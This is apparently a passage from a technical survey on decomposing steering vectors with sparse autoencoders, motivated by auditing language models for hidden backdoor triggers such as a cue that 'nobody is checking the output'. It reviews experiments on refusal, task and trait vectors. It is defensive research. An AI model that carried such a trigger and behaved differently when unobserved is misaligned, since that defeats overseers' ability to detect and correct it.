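The alternative is to throw away the encoder and keep the dictionary. For a given $v$ and $k$, the task is to find

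$$\min_{z}\;\lVert v-Wz\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert z\rVert_0\le k.$$

Mathematicians call this sparse approximation. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, so people use greedy methods. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) explains three of them.

Matching pursuit picks the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with $v$, subtracts that much of it, and repeats the step on the remainder. It never revises an earlier coefficient, which causes errors when directions overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all the chosen coefficients by least squares after every pick. Gradient pursuit replaces the exact recomputation with one step of gradient descent, which runs faster on the chips used for language models. If $r=v-Wz$ is the remainder and $u$ lists the inner products of $r$ with the chosen directions (zero for the rest), the step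 is

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta u,\qquad \eta=\frac{(Wu)^{\top}r}{\lVert Wu\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size that reduces the error the most.

The vector in the earlier example is the first of two directions minus the second, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Matching pursuit gives the first latent a coefficient of 0.5 and the second −0.75, while orthogonal matching pursuit finds the true coefficients, 1 and −1. Google DeepMind's version of gradient pursuit only allows positive coefficients, as the SAE does. After choosing the first latent, it finds no direction with a positive inner product with the remainder, so it stops with a reconstruction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the vector. Dropping the encoder therefore solves the problem with the bias, but it doesn't solve the problem with negative coefficients unless the method allows them.

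Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, select latents with learned masks. Each latent has a coefficient $z_i$, which may be negative, and a gate $q_i$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts both to minimise

$$1-\cos\bigl(v,\;W(z\odot q)\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert q\rVert_0 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the last term is the expected number of open gates. During training the gates are random, with learned probabilities, because gradient descent could not adjust a gate that simply switched between 0 and 1. The penalty is the same for a large coefficient as for a small one, whereas the usual penalty on $\lVert z\rVert_1$ also shrinks the coefficients that it keeps.

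*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses a variant of orthogonal matching pursuit to choose where to intervene in a transformer. The theorems that would guarantee the right selection don't apply in its setting, because the dictionaries are too redundant and correlated. It therefore treats the selections as proposals and tests each one by running the modified model.

Google DeepMind's update compared gradient pursuit with the SAE encoder more directly. On ordinary activations, the two methods agreed about which latents were strongly active, but their values for weakly active latents were barely correlated. So the labels an auditor reads beyond the first few depend partly on the choice of algorithm. The update also found that SAEs trained with a looser sparsity limit had better dictionaries, even for reconstructions with few latents. In a one-layer model, the dictionary of an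 SAE with about 99 active latents did best at every level of sparsity, and a random dictionary of the same size did very poorly.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a new SAE on steering vectors instead of activations. Its decoder has no bias, so each reconstruction is just a weighted sum of the learned directions. This design removes the mismatch between steering vectors and activations. However, the new SAE doesn't keep the existing latents or their labels, so researchers have to work out what each new direction means after training.

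### Where a few latents were enough

The clearest success comes from Rajaram and colleagues, who worked with LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a language model with an image encoder. For each of 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, they made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations on images of one class from those on images of the other. Adding such a vector at the image tokens changes the model's description of the image. When they steered the model towards "pizza" on a photograph of hay bales on a farm, it generated a description of a picnic.

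They trained their own SAE, with about 32,000 latents, on captioned images. Fewer than 100 latents were enough to approximate the class vectors well. With as few as 20, the approximations steered about as well as the originals, judging by how far the description moved towards the new class and how coherent it stayed. A language model gave the scores, and human raters largely agreed with them. The latents also made sense, since those with positive coefficients were active on images of the target class and those with negative coefficients were active on images of the original class.

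Any vector becomes easier to fit as the number of latents grows. For a random vector and 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 20 most similar directions together reach a cosine of only about 0.26, and the best 100 reach about 0.5. Using their real dictionary, Rajaram and colleagues found random vectors much harder to approximate than the class vectors. The small numbers of latents needed therefore reflect something about the class vectors, not just the size of the dictionary.

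But this is a favourable case, because an image class is a concrete concept, the SAE was trained on many images, and each vector was a difference between two class averages. A trigger such as "nobody is checking the output" has none of these advantages.

An earlier experiment, described in the first part of Google DeepMind's update, took apart a vector for anger in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model. The vector is the difference between the model's activations on the words "Anger" and "Calm", and it is added to prompts that begin "I think you're". On the last token of "Anger", the most active latent accounted for 16% of the summed activation of all latents. Adding only this latent's direction produced more angry text than adding the original vector, for the same amount of damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

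One latent with a 16% share is a poor geometric reconstruction of the original vector, but it steers toward anger more effectively, presumably because the rest of the vector was mostly irrelevant to anger. Two details make the result less impressive. The most successful steering used the latent at just over 30 times its strength in the SAE's reconstruction, far outside its usual range. The test also counted continuations containing words from an anger vocabulary, so a latent that simply makes insults more likely would score well.

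### Task vectors and the problem of where to start

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model continues with "slow". A task vector is the average residual stream at the arrow tokens over many prompts for the same task. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task on a prompt without examples.

Kharlapenko and colleagues first decomposed such vectors in *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (2024). In Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), the encoder represented a task vector with about 100 latents. The reconstruction lost much of the vector's effect, and almost all of it for English-to-Spanish translation. Gradient pursuit did no better. In some cases, the first 30 or so latents it chose were dense, meaning they were active on most tokens and didn't help identify the task.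 But one task-related latent further down the list, used alone, steered almost as well as the whole reconstruction.

The method that worked optimises the latents' effect on the model's output and ignores how closely they reconstruct the task vector. It starts with the encoder's coefficients $z$ for the task vector, steers the model with the resulting combination of latents, and adjusts the coefficients to lower the model's loss on the correct answers plus a penalty on $\lVert z\rVert_1$. For most tasks, this left 8 to 15 latents in Phi-3 Mini and 5 to 15 in Gemma 1 2B. The cleaned vectors did as well as the originals or better. For example, when translating whole sentences, a cleaned vector made from single words had a loss of 14.68, compared with 18.13 for the original.

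*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this over more models and SAEs. In Gemma 1 2B, gradient pursuit did not preserve the effect with either 5 or 20 latents. Cleaning preserved the effect while reducing the number of active latents by 50–80% in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It worked better with SAEs that had a looser sparsity limit, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding about dictionaries.

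These results support the first version of the few-latent assumption, because small sets of latents produced the behaviour. They don't show that the original task vectors were sparse, because a cleaned vector is a different vector that also works, and the 2024 post rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The remaining latents also aren't all informative. Some of the dense latents survived the cleaning in Phi-3 Mini, and removing them significantly hurt performance.

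The objective has the same form as the one Qin and colleagues use to search for triggers, but the starting point differs. Kharlapenko and colleagues started from the encoder's output for a working task vector, and the optimisation failed when they used random coefficients instead. An auditor has no examples of the triggered behaviour from which to compute such a vector, and would have to start from one learned by optimisation, or without one. The search may therefore miss a good sparse solution even if one exists.

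The cleaned vectors contained what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution latents, which represent what the model is about to do. In ordinary text, the one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word. Earlier in the prompt, task-detection latents detect that a pair of antonyms has just been completed. When the researchers disabled these, the task-execution latents stopped working too.

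A trigger is more like the second kind, which the model detects in its input before it acts. The 2024 post reports that cleaning can often find detection latents too, but only when the vector is added to an output token instead of the arrow, in a prompt with one meaningless example, "X → Y". The optimisation rewards the same behaviour in both cases, but the latents it returns depend on where in the prompt the researcher adds the vector.

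### Readable latents and effective latents

In the anger experiment, the latent that looked relevant also worked for steering. Google DeepMind's second example, a vector for weddings, shows that relevant-looking latents don't always work. The vector is the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE decomposed it into many interpretable latents, including several near-duplicates for the word "weddings" and others for "constantly", plurals and words ending in "-ly".

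A vector made from the hand-picked readable latents was worse than the original at every strength. The full difference between the SAE's two reconstructions came close to the original, so the dictionary contained most of what mattered. The researchers traced much of the gap to three to five latents that the original vector subtracts, which were active at the end of the negative prompt and seemed to be about the word "constantly". Subtracting them improved the steering drastically, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

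Someone who read only the list would have chosen the wedding latents and correctly identified the topic. But the list also included latents that were essential for the effect despite having no apparent connection with weddings. If nobody knew a vector's meaning in advance, they would have to test the latents in the model to tell which labels to take seriously.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusal with better tests. It ranks the latents in a small model's refusal direction in three ways: by running the direction through the encoder, by similarity to the decoder directions, and by how much more active each latent is on refusals than on wrong answers. All the latents it finds concern aspects of tone, such as hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. It then tests which of these latents have an effect.

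Only one does, a latent that produces the standard opening word of a refusal ("As" in English, with its Chinese equivalent). Three other latents separate refusals from wrong answers better than it does. The apology latent is active on 97% of refusals, but steering along it never made the model begin with an apology, even at strengths that were more than enough for the opening-word latent. A reader of this list would correctly guess that the vector relates to refusing, but the one latent that matters only describes how the reply begins, not which requests the model refuses.

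### The same vector in two dictionaries

Researchers have taken apart the refusal vector more often than any other, and the number of latents they find varies a great deal. The largest known influence on that number is the text the SAE was trained on.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile, a collection of web pages and other text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. They computed the refusal direction by taking the average activation at the end of 64 harmful instructions and subtracting the average at the end of 64 harmless ones.

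They found the coordinates by encoding the harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages, a remedy Mayne and colleagues also propose. This keeps the encoder's inputs normal and allows negative coefficients. They then took the top $k$ latents and refitted the coefficients by linear regression. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to fit the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

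The latents' labels also differed between the two SAEs. In the chat SAE, the top two latents were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third, which had a negative coefficient, was active at the end of harmless requests. In the web-text SAE, the top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second was active on line breaks in text about chemistry. An auditor who saw only the web-text SAE's labels could not have guessed that the vector was related to harm.

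Standard measures of SAE quality barely indicated that the web-text SAE would fit the refusal direction worse than the chat SAE. On chat data, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web-text SAE explained 75%. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare on the web for an SAE with 32,768 latents to learn one for them. The web-text SAE's latent most similar to the refusal direction responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists", a broader concept than a harmful request. Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data fitted the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the data mattered more than the model.

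The dictionary may likewise lack latents for a backdoor trigger. Triggers such as low oversight, or a sign that the model is in real use, may be as rare on the web as harmful instructions. If so, even a perfectly sparse mechanism in the model would look like dozens of unrelated latents. A long, unreadable list of latents is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour needs many directions. Training an SAE on more suitable text could help, but choosing that text requires some idea of the trigger.

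*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) examines refusal in another model, Phi-3 Mini. Its refusal direction came from comparing the model's weights with those of a version edited to stop refusing. Gradient pursuit reconstructed this direction from two latents, and the reconstruction did at least as well as the original. Judging by the texts that activate them most strongly, both latents relate to refusal, and one seems to respond more to apologies. A second sparse approximation algorithm found the same two latents, as did encoding both sets of prompts and subtracting.

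Even at this small scale, the reconstruction closest to the original vector used three latents, while the most effective one used four and worked nearly as well as a vector optimised for the purpose. Results were worse with more or fewer than four. According to the post, these results may not be robust, because they rest on one model and 100 test prompts, and the original direction may not have been the best one to rebuild.

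Both studies removed the direction from the model's activations and checked whether the model stopped refusing. For Qwen, removing the best chat latent worked slightly better than removing the full refusal direction. This shows that the model needs the direction to refuse. The few-latent assumption is instead about adding latents to produce a behaviour that would not otherwise occur, and a latent could pass only one of these tests.

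*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers with the average of the decoder directions of a few refusal latents and, in a separate test, sets those latents to zero. It repeats both tests with an equal number of random latents and with random vectors. These controls matter whenever a reconstruction seems to work, because a strong push in almost any direction can disturb a model enough to change its answers.

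### Vectors without a sparse description

The same 2024 post had less success with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers built a mean-difference vector from multiple-choice answers and tested it on a user who thinks everyone should eat candy for every meal. Phi-3 Mini agreed when steered with the original vector. With a reconstruction of the vector from three latents, one reply began "Yes, I agree" but then called the idea bad.

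The latents were hard to interpret. One was active on answers that were sometimes wrong, one on repeated phrases, and one on text after a multiple-choice answer. At least the last probably reflects the format of the prompts used to build the vector and has little to do with sycophancy. The researchers found no sparse combination of latents that reproduced the effect in Gemma or Gemma 2.

They also tried vectors from MELBO, which optimises a vector to change later activations as much as possible. One vector made Phi-3 Mini start its answers to a multiplication problem with an asterisk. They rebuilt its effect on a later layer with two latents. Steering along the first made the model output "NO" and then break down, and steering along the second turned instructions into arithmetic problems. For Gemma, a reconstruction with 16 latents kept the original vector's wordy style and one repeated phrase,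 though a formatting error affected that test. The researchers found no accurate reconstruction for the other MELBO vectors and called their results weak.

This experiment is small and informal, but its vectors are the closest of any here to those an auditor would have. The vectors for refusal, sycophancy, tasks and image classes come from averages of activations or from the weights of an edited model. If activations are sparse sums of features, the difference between two averages should also be fairly sparse, at least when the prompts differ in only a few respects. There is no similar reason to expect an optimised vector to be sparse, because optimisation can use any direction that the later layers respond to, even if the model's own activations never go in that direction.

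Optimised vectors are therefore probably harder to read than the successes with mean-difference vectors suggest. Kharlapenko and colleagues avoid part of the problem by optimising the latents' coefficients directly, but their method depends on starting from a mean activation. Rajaram and colleagues tested dozens of vectors and compared them with random ones. Nobody has yet done the same with vectors that optimisation alone produced for a set of known triggers.

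### Whether another SAE would give the same latents

Even a sparse, readable and effective reconstruction describes the vector in terms of one particular dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ask how much of a dictionary would reappear if the same training were repeated from a different random initialization.

They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

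SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained with different random seeds on one of the feedforward layers of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of those unmatched latents had good labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of the United States Supreme Court.

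Suppose that 20 latents reconstruct a vector well. If the 30% of latents with a close counterpart after retraining with another seed were spread evenly, only about six of those 20 would have one. The second SAE might well rebuild the vector just as accurately with different latents and different labels. Success at a small $k$ therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses those latents as its units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

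Some of the instability depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had found that ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents reduced it. The higher match rate Peng and colleagues found between SAEs of different sizes fits this pattern, since it concerns the directions in a small dictionary. The Llama results come from a feedforward layer's outputs. In the residual stream, overlap was lower in two of the smaller models and higher in Pythia.

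The most frequently active latents tended to recur in all the SAEs, and the rarest tended to appear in only one, though the relationship isn't simple. A latent for a common topic like fruit has a good chance of recurring in another SAE. For a rare situation that an auditor might worry about, one SAE may have a suitable latent and another may not.

An auditor can turn this into a check by decomposing the same vector with several SAEs and looking for concepts that appear in more than one list. The SAEs need different random seeds, which published collections don't always provide. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Kissane and colleagues trained a single SAE on each dataset, and they say a more rigorous version of their experiment would vary the random seed, among other things.

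## Evidence from steering with chosen latents

When a whole vector changes a model's behaviour, it is hard to tell which of the vector's latents caused the change. A more direct experiment is to pick a latent by its label, steer along it alone and see what the model does. This tests the second of the four conditions for reading a trigger, that a few latents for a concept are enough to produce an effect.

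Nearly all experiments of this kind test whether steering makes the model write about the concept. A trigger latent needs to cause the backdoor behavior instead. In the fruit backdoor, steering towards fruit should make the model refuse, whether or not it mentions fruit.

### Adding and clamping

The simplest way to steer along latent $i$ is to add a multiple of its decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i .$$

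Here $m_i$ is usually the latent's largest activation on some body of text. Steering at $\alpha=1$ is then about as strong as the latent's activation ever gets without steering, which makes steering strengths comparable between latents.

Clamping fixes the latent's activation at a chosen value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen run the activation through the SAE, set aside the reconstruction error $x-\hat{x}$, overwrite the activation of latent $i$ with $\alpha$, decode, and add the error back. Everything except latent $i$ cancels, so the result is

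$$x' = x + \bigl(\alpha - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i .$$

Clamping is therefore also addition along $d_i$, but with a strength that varies by token. It adds the full $\alpha$ where the latent is inactive and nothing where the latent's activation is already $\alpha$. On text unrelated to the concept, clamping and fixed-strength addition do almost the same thing. Clamping to zero removes the latent's contribution.

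### One latent per concept

Most of the debate about single latents refers to *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built from the labels of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia. They sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and treated each label as a concept. The model has to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. To test the SAE, they added the decoder direction of the one latent with that label.

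A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for relevance to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best of 14 strengths and another five to compute the score.

Jørgensen and Hansen print two answers that show how this works. With a latent for alcohol clamped on, Gemma 2 9B correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gave it 1.5 overall. With a latent for China clamped on, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept but 0 overall, because it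 did not answer the question.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects its concept in text. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
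| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen as the best detector | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe (a direction trained only to detect) | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector optimised only for its effect on the output | 0.026 | 0.912 |

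The labelled latent did much worse than prompting and fine-tuning and somewhat worse than a mean-difference vector. The mean-difference vector beat the latent on about 59% of concepts, counting each tie as half a win, so the two are closer than their average scores indicate.

ReFT-r1 is the most useful comparison for the few-latent assumption. Like the SAE latent, it steers by adding a single direction, but that direction is learned and can be any in the space. The difference between ReFT-r1's score of 0.543 and the SAE's 0.165 roughly measures how much performance is lost by restricting the direction to a particular latent. The measure is rough because Wu and colleagues chose the strengths separately for each method and another latent might have suited the concept better.

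The vector in the last row is the closest to the one an auditor would learn. Wu and colleagues optimised it to make example answers containing the concept more likely, and it came last. They fixed the length of the other learned directions at 1 during training, but couldn't get this vector to steer well that way, so they left its length free. It may have failed more because of that set-up than because of a general problem with optimised vectors. Still, an optimised vector can evidently fit its training texts and fail on new instructions.

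The two SAE rows are directly relevant to trigger labels. When Wu and colleagues replaced the labelled latent with the one that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe also detects concepts well without steering well. So a direction can track a concept almost perfectly even if steering with it doesn't make the model write about that concept.

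AxBench does not isolate the second condition, because a latent can fail on the benchmark simply by having the wrong label. Wu and colleagues write that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards individual tokens and miss abstract ideas, and that the SAE scores partly reflect this.

For every method in AxBench, stronger steering also made the answers steadily less relevant to the instructions. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) found a similar tradeoff for refusal in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. Amplifying refusal latents in Phi-3 Mini made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse on general benchmarks, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

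### Latents that detect and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute much of the poor result to the choice of latents. Some latents mainly respond to what the model has read, while others mainly influence what it writes next. To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first normalise the latent's decoder direction in the usual way and multiply it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the ones the latent would promote if it acted directly on the output.

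The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in that list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If it has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$, then

$$P=\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

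This takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. (Their way of amplifying differs slightly from clamping. They pass on the SAE's altered reconstruction without adding the error back, so the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture.)

They scored 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

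A latent in layer 8 of the 2B model activates on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Under moderate steering along this latent, the model continued "She saw a" in an ordinary way. Under strong steering, it wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering along it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

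The few latents with high input and output scores behaved more like those with high input scores only. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with word co-occurrence statistics. Steering with latents that had high input scores tended to produce words that often occur with the latent's top token, regardless of output score.

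On AxBench, dropping latents with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (a 21% gain). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the scores that Wu and colleagues had published (0.191 and 0.140). Arad and colleagues' own scores were already higher than those before any filtering, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because judge models are unstable. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 on both layers.

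The filter also changes which concepts the average covers. If a concept's latent has a low output score, the filter drops the concept rather than replacing the latent with a better one. The average over the remaining concepts shows that the output score can pick out latents that steer well, but not that more of the 500 concepts have such a latent.

### Choosing the concepts to suit the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen go further in the same direction. Their pipeline, which matches latents to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, treats each latent as a detector. It counts the share of a post's tokens on which the latent is active and predicts the tag if that share exceeds a threshold. A version of the F1 score, adjusted for how common the tag is, measures how good the predictions are:

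$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the correct detections, false alarms and misses, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. High-scoring latents are therefore those that don't activate on posts without the tag.

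The pipeline discards latents with very low output scores and tags with fewer than 50 posts, then keeps the 50 best tag-latent pairs. Jørgensen and Hansen ran it on 11 forums, from cooking to law, with SAEs of 131,072 latents at layers 17 and 32 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They clamped each chosen latent at a strength selected by cross-validation.

For several forums, the average AxBench score was level with the LoRA reference. Prompting still scored higher, so the claim in the paper's title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines" holds for some baselines but not for prompting, the simplest one. On the concept rating alone, most of the gap between latents and prompting disappeared, which is good evidence that the tags describe what the latents do. A hundred random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as in AxBench.

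The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They took the LoRA figures from Wu and colleagues, who had measured them on the AxBench concepts. Prompting also did better on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, presumably because "baseball" is an easier request than a long, automatically generated description, so LoRA might well have done better on the tags too.

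More importantly, the pipeline starts from every latent and every sufficiently common tag and keeps only the best-matching pairs, which include at most 50 of the 131,072 latents. The result shows that some concepts have a latent that both detects them and brings them into the model's answers. It doesn't show that any particular concept, such as the unknown trigger an auditor is looking for, is among them. The experiment gives no steering results for tags outside the top 50.

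The judge's mistakes, by contrast, make the scores too low. A latent tagged "cavalry" made the model write about a horse, and one tagged "spain" made it write a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept, but an auditor would count them as near misses, or perhaps successes.

In an appendix, Jørgensen and Hansen report repeating the experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well. They used Llama Scope SAEs, the same ones Qin and colleagues used in their trigger searches. The cause could be the SAEs, the layer or the range of strengths, and Jørgensen and Hansen don't say which. The best single-latent results therefore come from a different model and a different set of SAEs than the ones used to look for triggers.

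### Whether a readable dictionary steers better

If latents with clear labels also steered more effectively, an auditor could at least prefer SAEs with good labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* on 90 SAEs they trained, covering three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe a latent and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured usefulness by the average AxBench score of 100 latents from each SAE.

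The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between an SAE's interpretability and how well it steered was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 with about 50 active latents per token). With 520 or more active latents, it was slightly negative but not reliably different from zero.

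Wang and colleagues also propose another way of choosing latents. They amplify a latent and measure how much the average log-probability of the model's top few next tokens changes, in either direction. Choosing the latents with the largest changes gave these average steering scores:

| Model | All latents | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
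| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 13% to 41%. Wang and colleagues also try several groups of latents on the steering task and keep the best group for each SAE, which raises the scores. Interpretability did not predict how much an SAE gained from this selection ($\tau_b=-0.069$).

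These correlations all compare whole SAEs. Within a single SAE, latents with clear labels might still steer better than latents with vague ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their results do show that the SAE with the best labels won't necessarily have the latents with the strongest effects.

### Steering with hundreds of latents

Broad traits such as toxicity or sycophancy have no obvious single latent, and researchers who steer towards them tend to use many latents, far more than the 20 that were enough for image classes or the 5 to 15 left after cleaning task vectors.

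Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use latents to improve an ordinary steering vector. They find the $k$ latents whose activations best separate examples with and without a trait, multiply those activations by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, and compute the steering vector from the altered activations. For a mean-difference vector this comes to

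$$v' = v+(m-1)\sum_{j\in I_k}\bigl(\bar f_j^{\,+}-\bar f_j^{\,-}\bigr)\,d_j ,$$

where $I_k$ is the set of chosen latents, and $\bar f_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_j^{\,-}$ are latent $j$'s average activations on the two kinds of example. The original vector stays in, so this is not a test of whether the $k$ latents are enough by themselves.

On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried values of $k$ from 50 to 50,000, out of 131,072 latents. The best $k$ varied with $m$, with no clear pattern. For mean-difference vectors, the share of answers that steering turned towards the desired trait rose from 18% to 24% for sycophancy, from 28% to 30% for corrigibility and from 20% to 36% for left-leaning political speech. Each test had 50 prompts, so a gain of 6 points is three answers. On Gemma 2 2B, where $k$ was 50 or 100, the share rose by 2 to 4 points for three of the six traits, stayed the same for two and fell for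 one.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) builds the vector from latents alone. It adds the decoder directions of latents more active on positive examples and subtracts those of latents more active on negative ones, weighting each by its average activation. The tasks are trusting the prompt over memorised facts, writing positively and avoiding toxic language. As the number of latents grew from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly at first, then levelled off and sometimes fell.

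These sets do about as well as a full mean-difference vector. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of non-toxic continuations was 62.5% without steering, 70.8% with the full vector and 73.8% with latents selected by the difference in their average activations. A few hundred of the 65,000 latents can therefore produce this effect, but that is still far too many labels for an auditor to read.

Liu and colleagues also show that the ranking is unreliable. They made 32 new sets of 100 latents, each time keeping the top 50 and drawing the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave some of a concept's latents low in the ranking.

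Their own method, NIFS, adds the nearest neighbours of the top latents by decoder direction. Most of the gains are between 0 and 3 percentage points. The largest, from 80.8% to 85.3% non-toxic text on Llama 2 7B, is doubtful. According to an appendix, the underlying method scores unusually high on this task because the model collapses and stops writing meaningful text, which counts as non-toxic. Liu and colleagues limited that set to 100 latents because larger sets visibly degraded the output.

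Neither group tried steering with just one latent, or with ten, on the same tasks, so their results can't show how much the other latents add. A handful might do nearly as well.

The labels give a reason to doubt that a reader would recognise the right handful. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, the five latents with the largest differences in average activation had these labels, in order:

1. creativity and personal expression in the arts
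2. differing perspectives and values in relationships
3. medical test results
4. strong frustration or anger
5. explicit sexual expressions

An auditor who read all five might guess from the last two that the concept was toxicity, but would have no chance after reading only the first three. The examples for this ranking came from a dataset of toxic sentences and their polite versions, so the ranking was based on far better information about the concept than is available in a trigger search.

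### Whether a trigger latent would set off the behaviour

The concepts that steer best through one latent are common topics with distinctive vocabulary, such as China, dinosaurs, alcohol and Formula 1. Fruit, which the simplest toy triggers use, is a similar kind of concept, so those triggers are a favourable case. Traits like toxicity and sycophancy respond to larger sets of latents, but nobody in these studies looked for the smallest set that works. None of the studies covers situations like "nobody is checking the output".

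The evidence conflicts on whether latents that detect a concept can also steer. The best detectors in AxBench steered poorly, and Arad and colleagues rarely found a latent with both high input and high output scores. However, Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents mainly for detection, and removing the output score from their pipeline made only a modest difference. Their alcohol and dinosaur latents came from layer 17 of 42, a depth where Arad and colleagues found output scores near zero.

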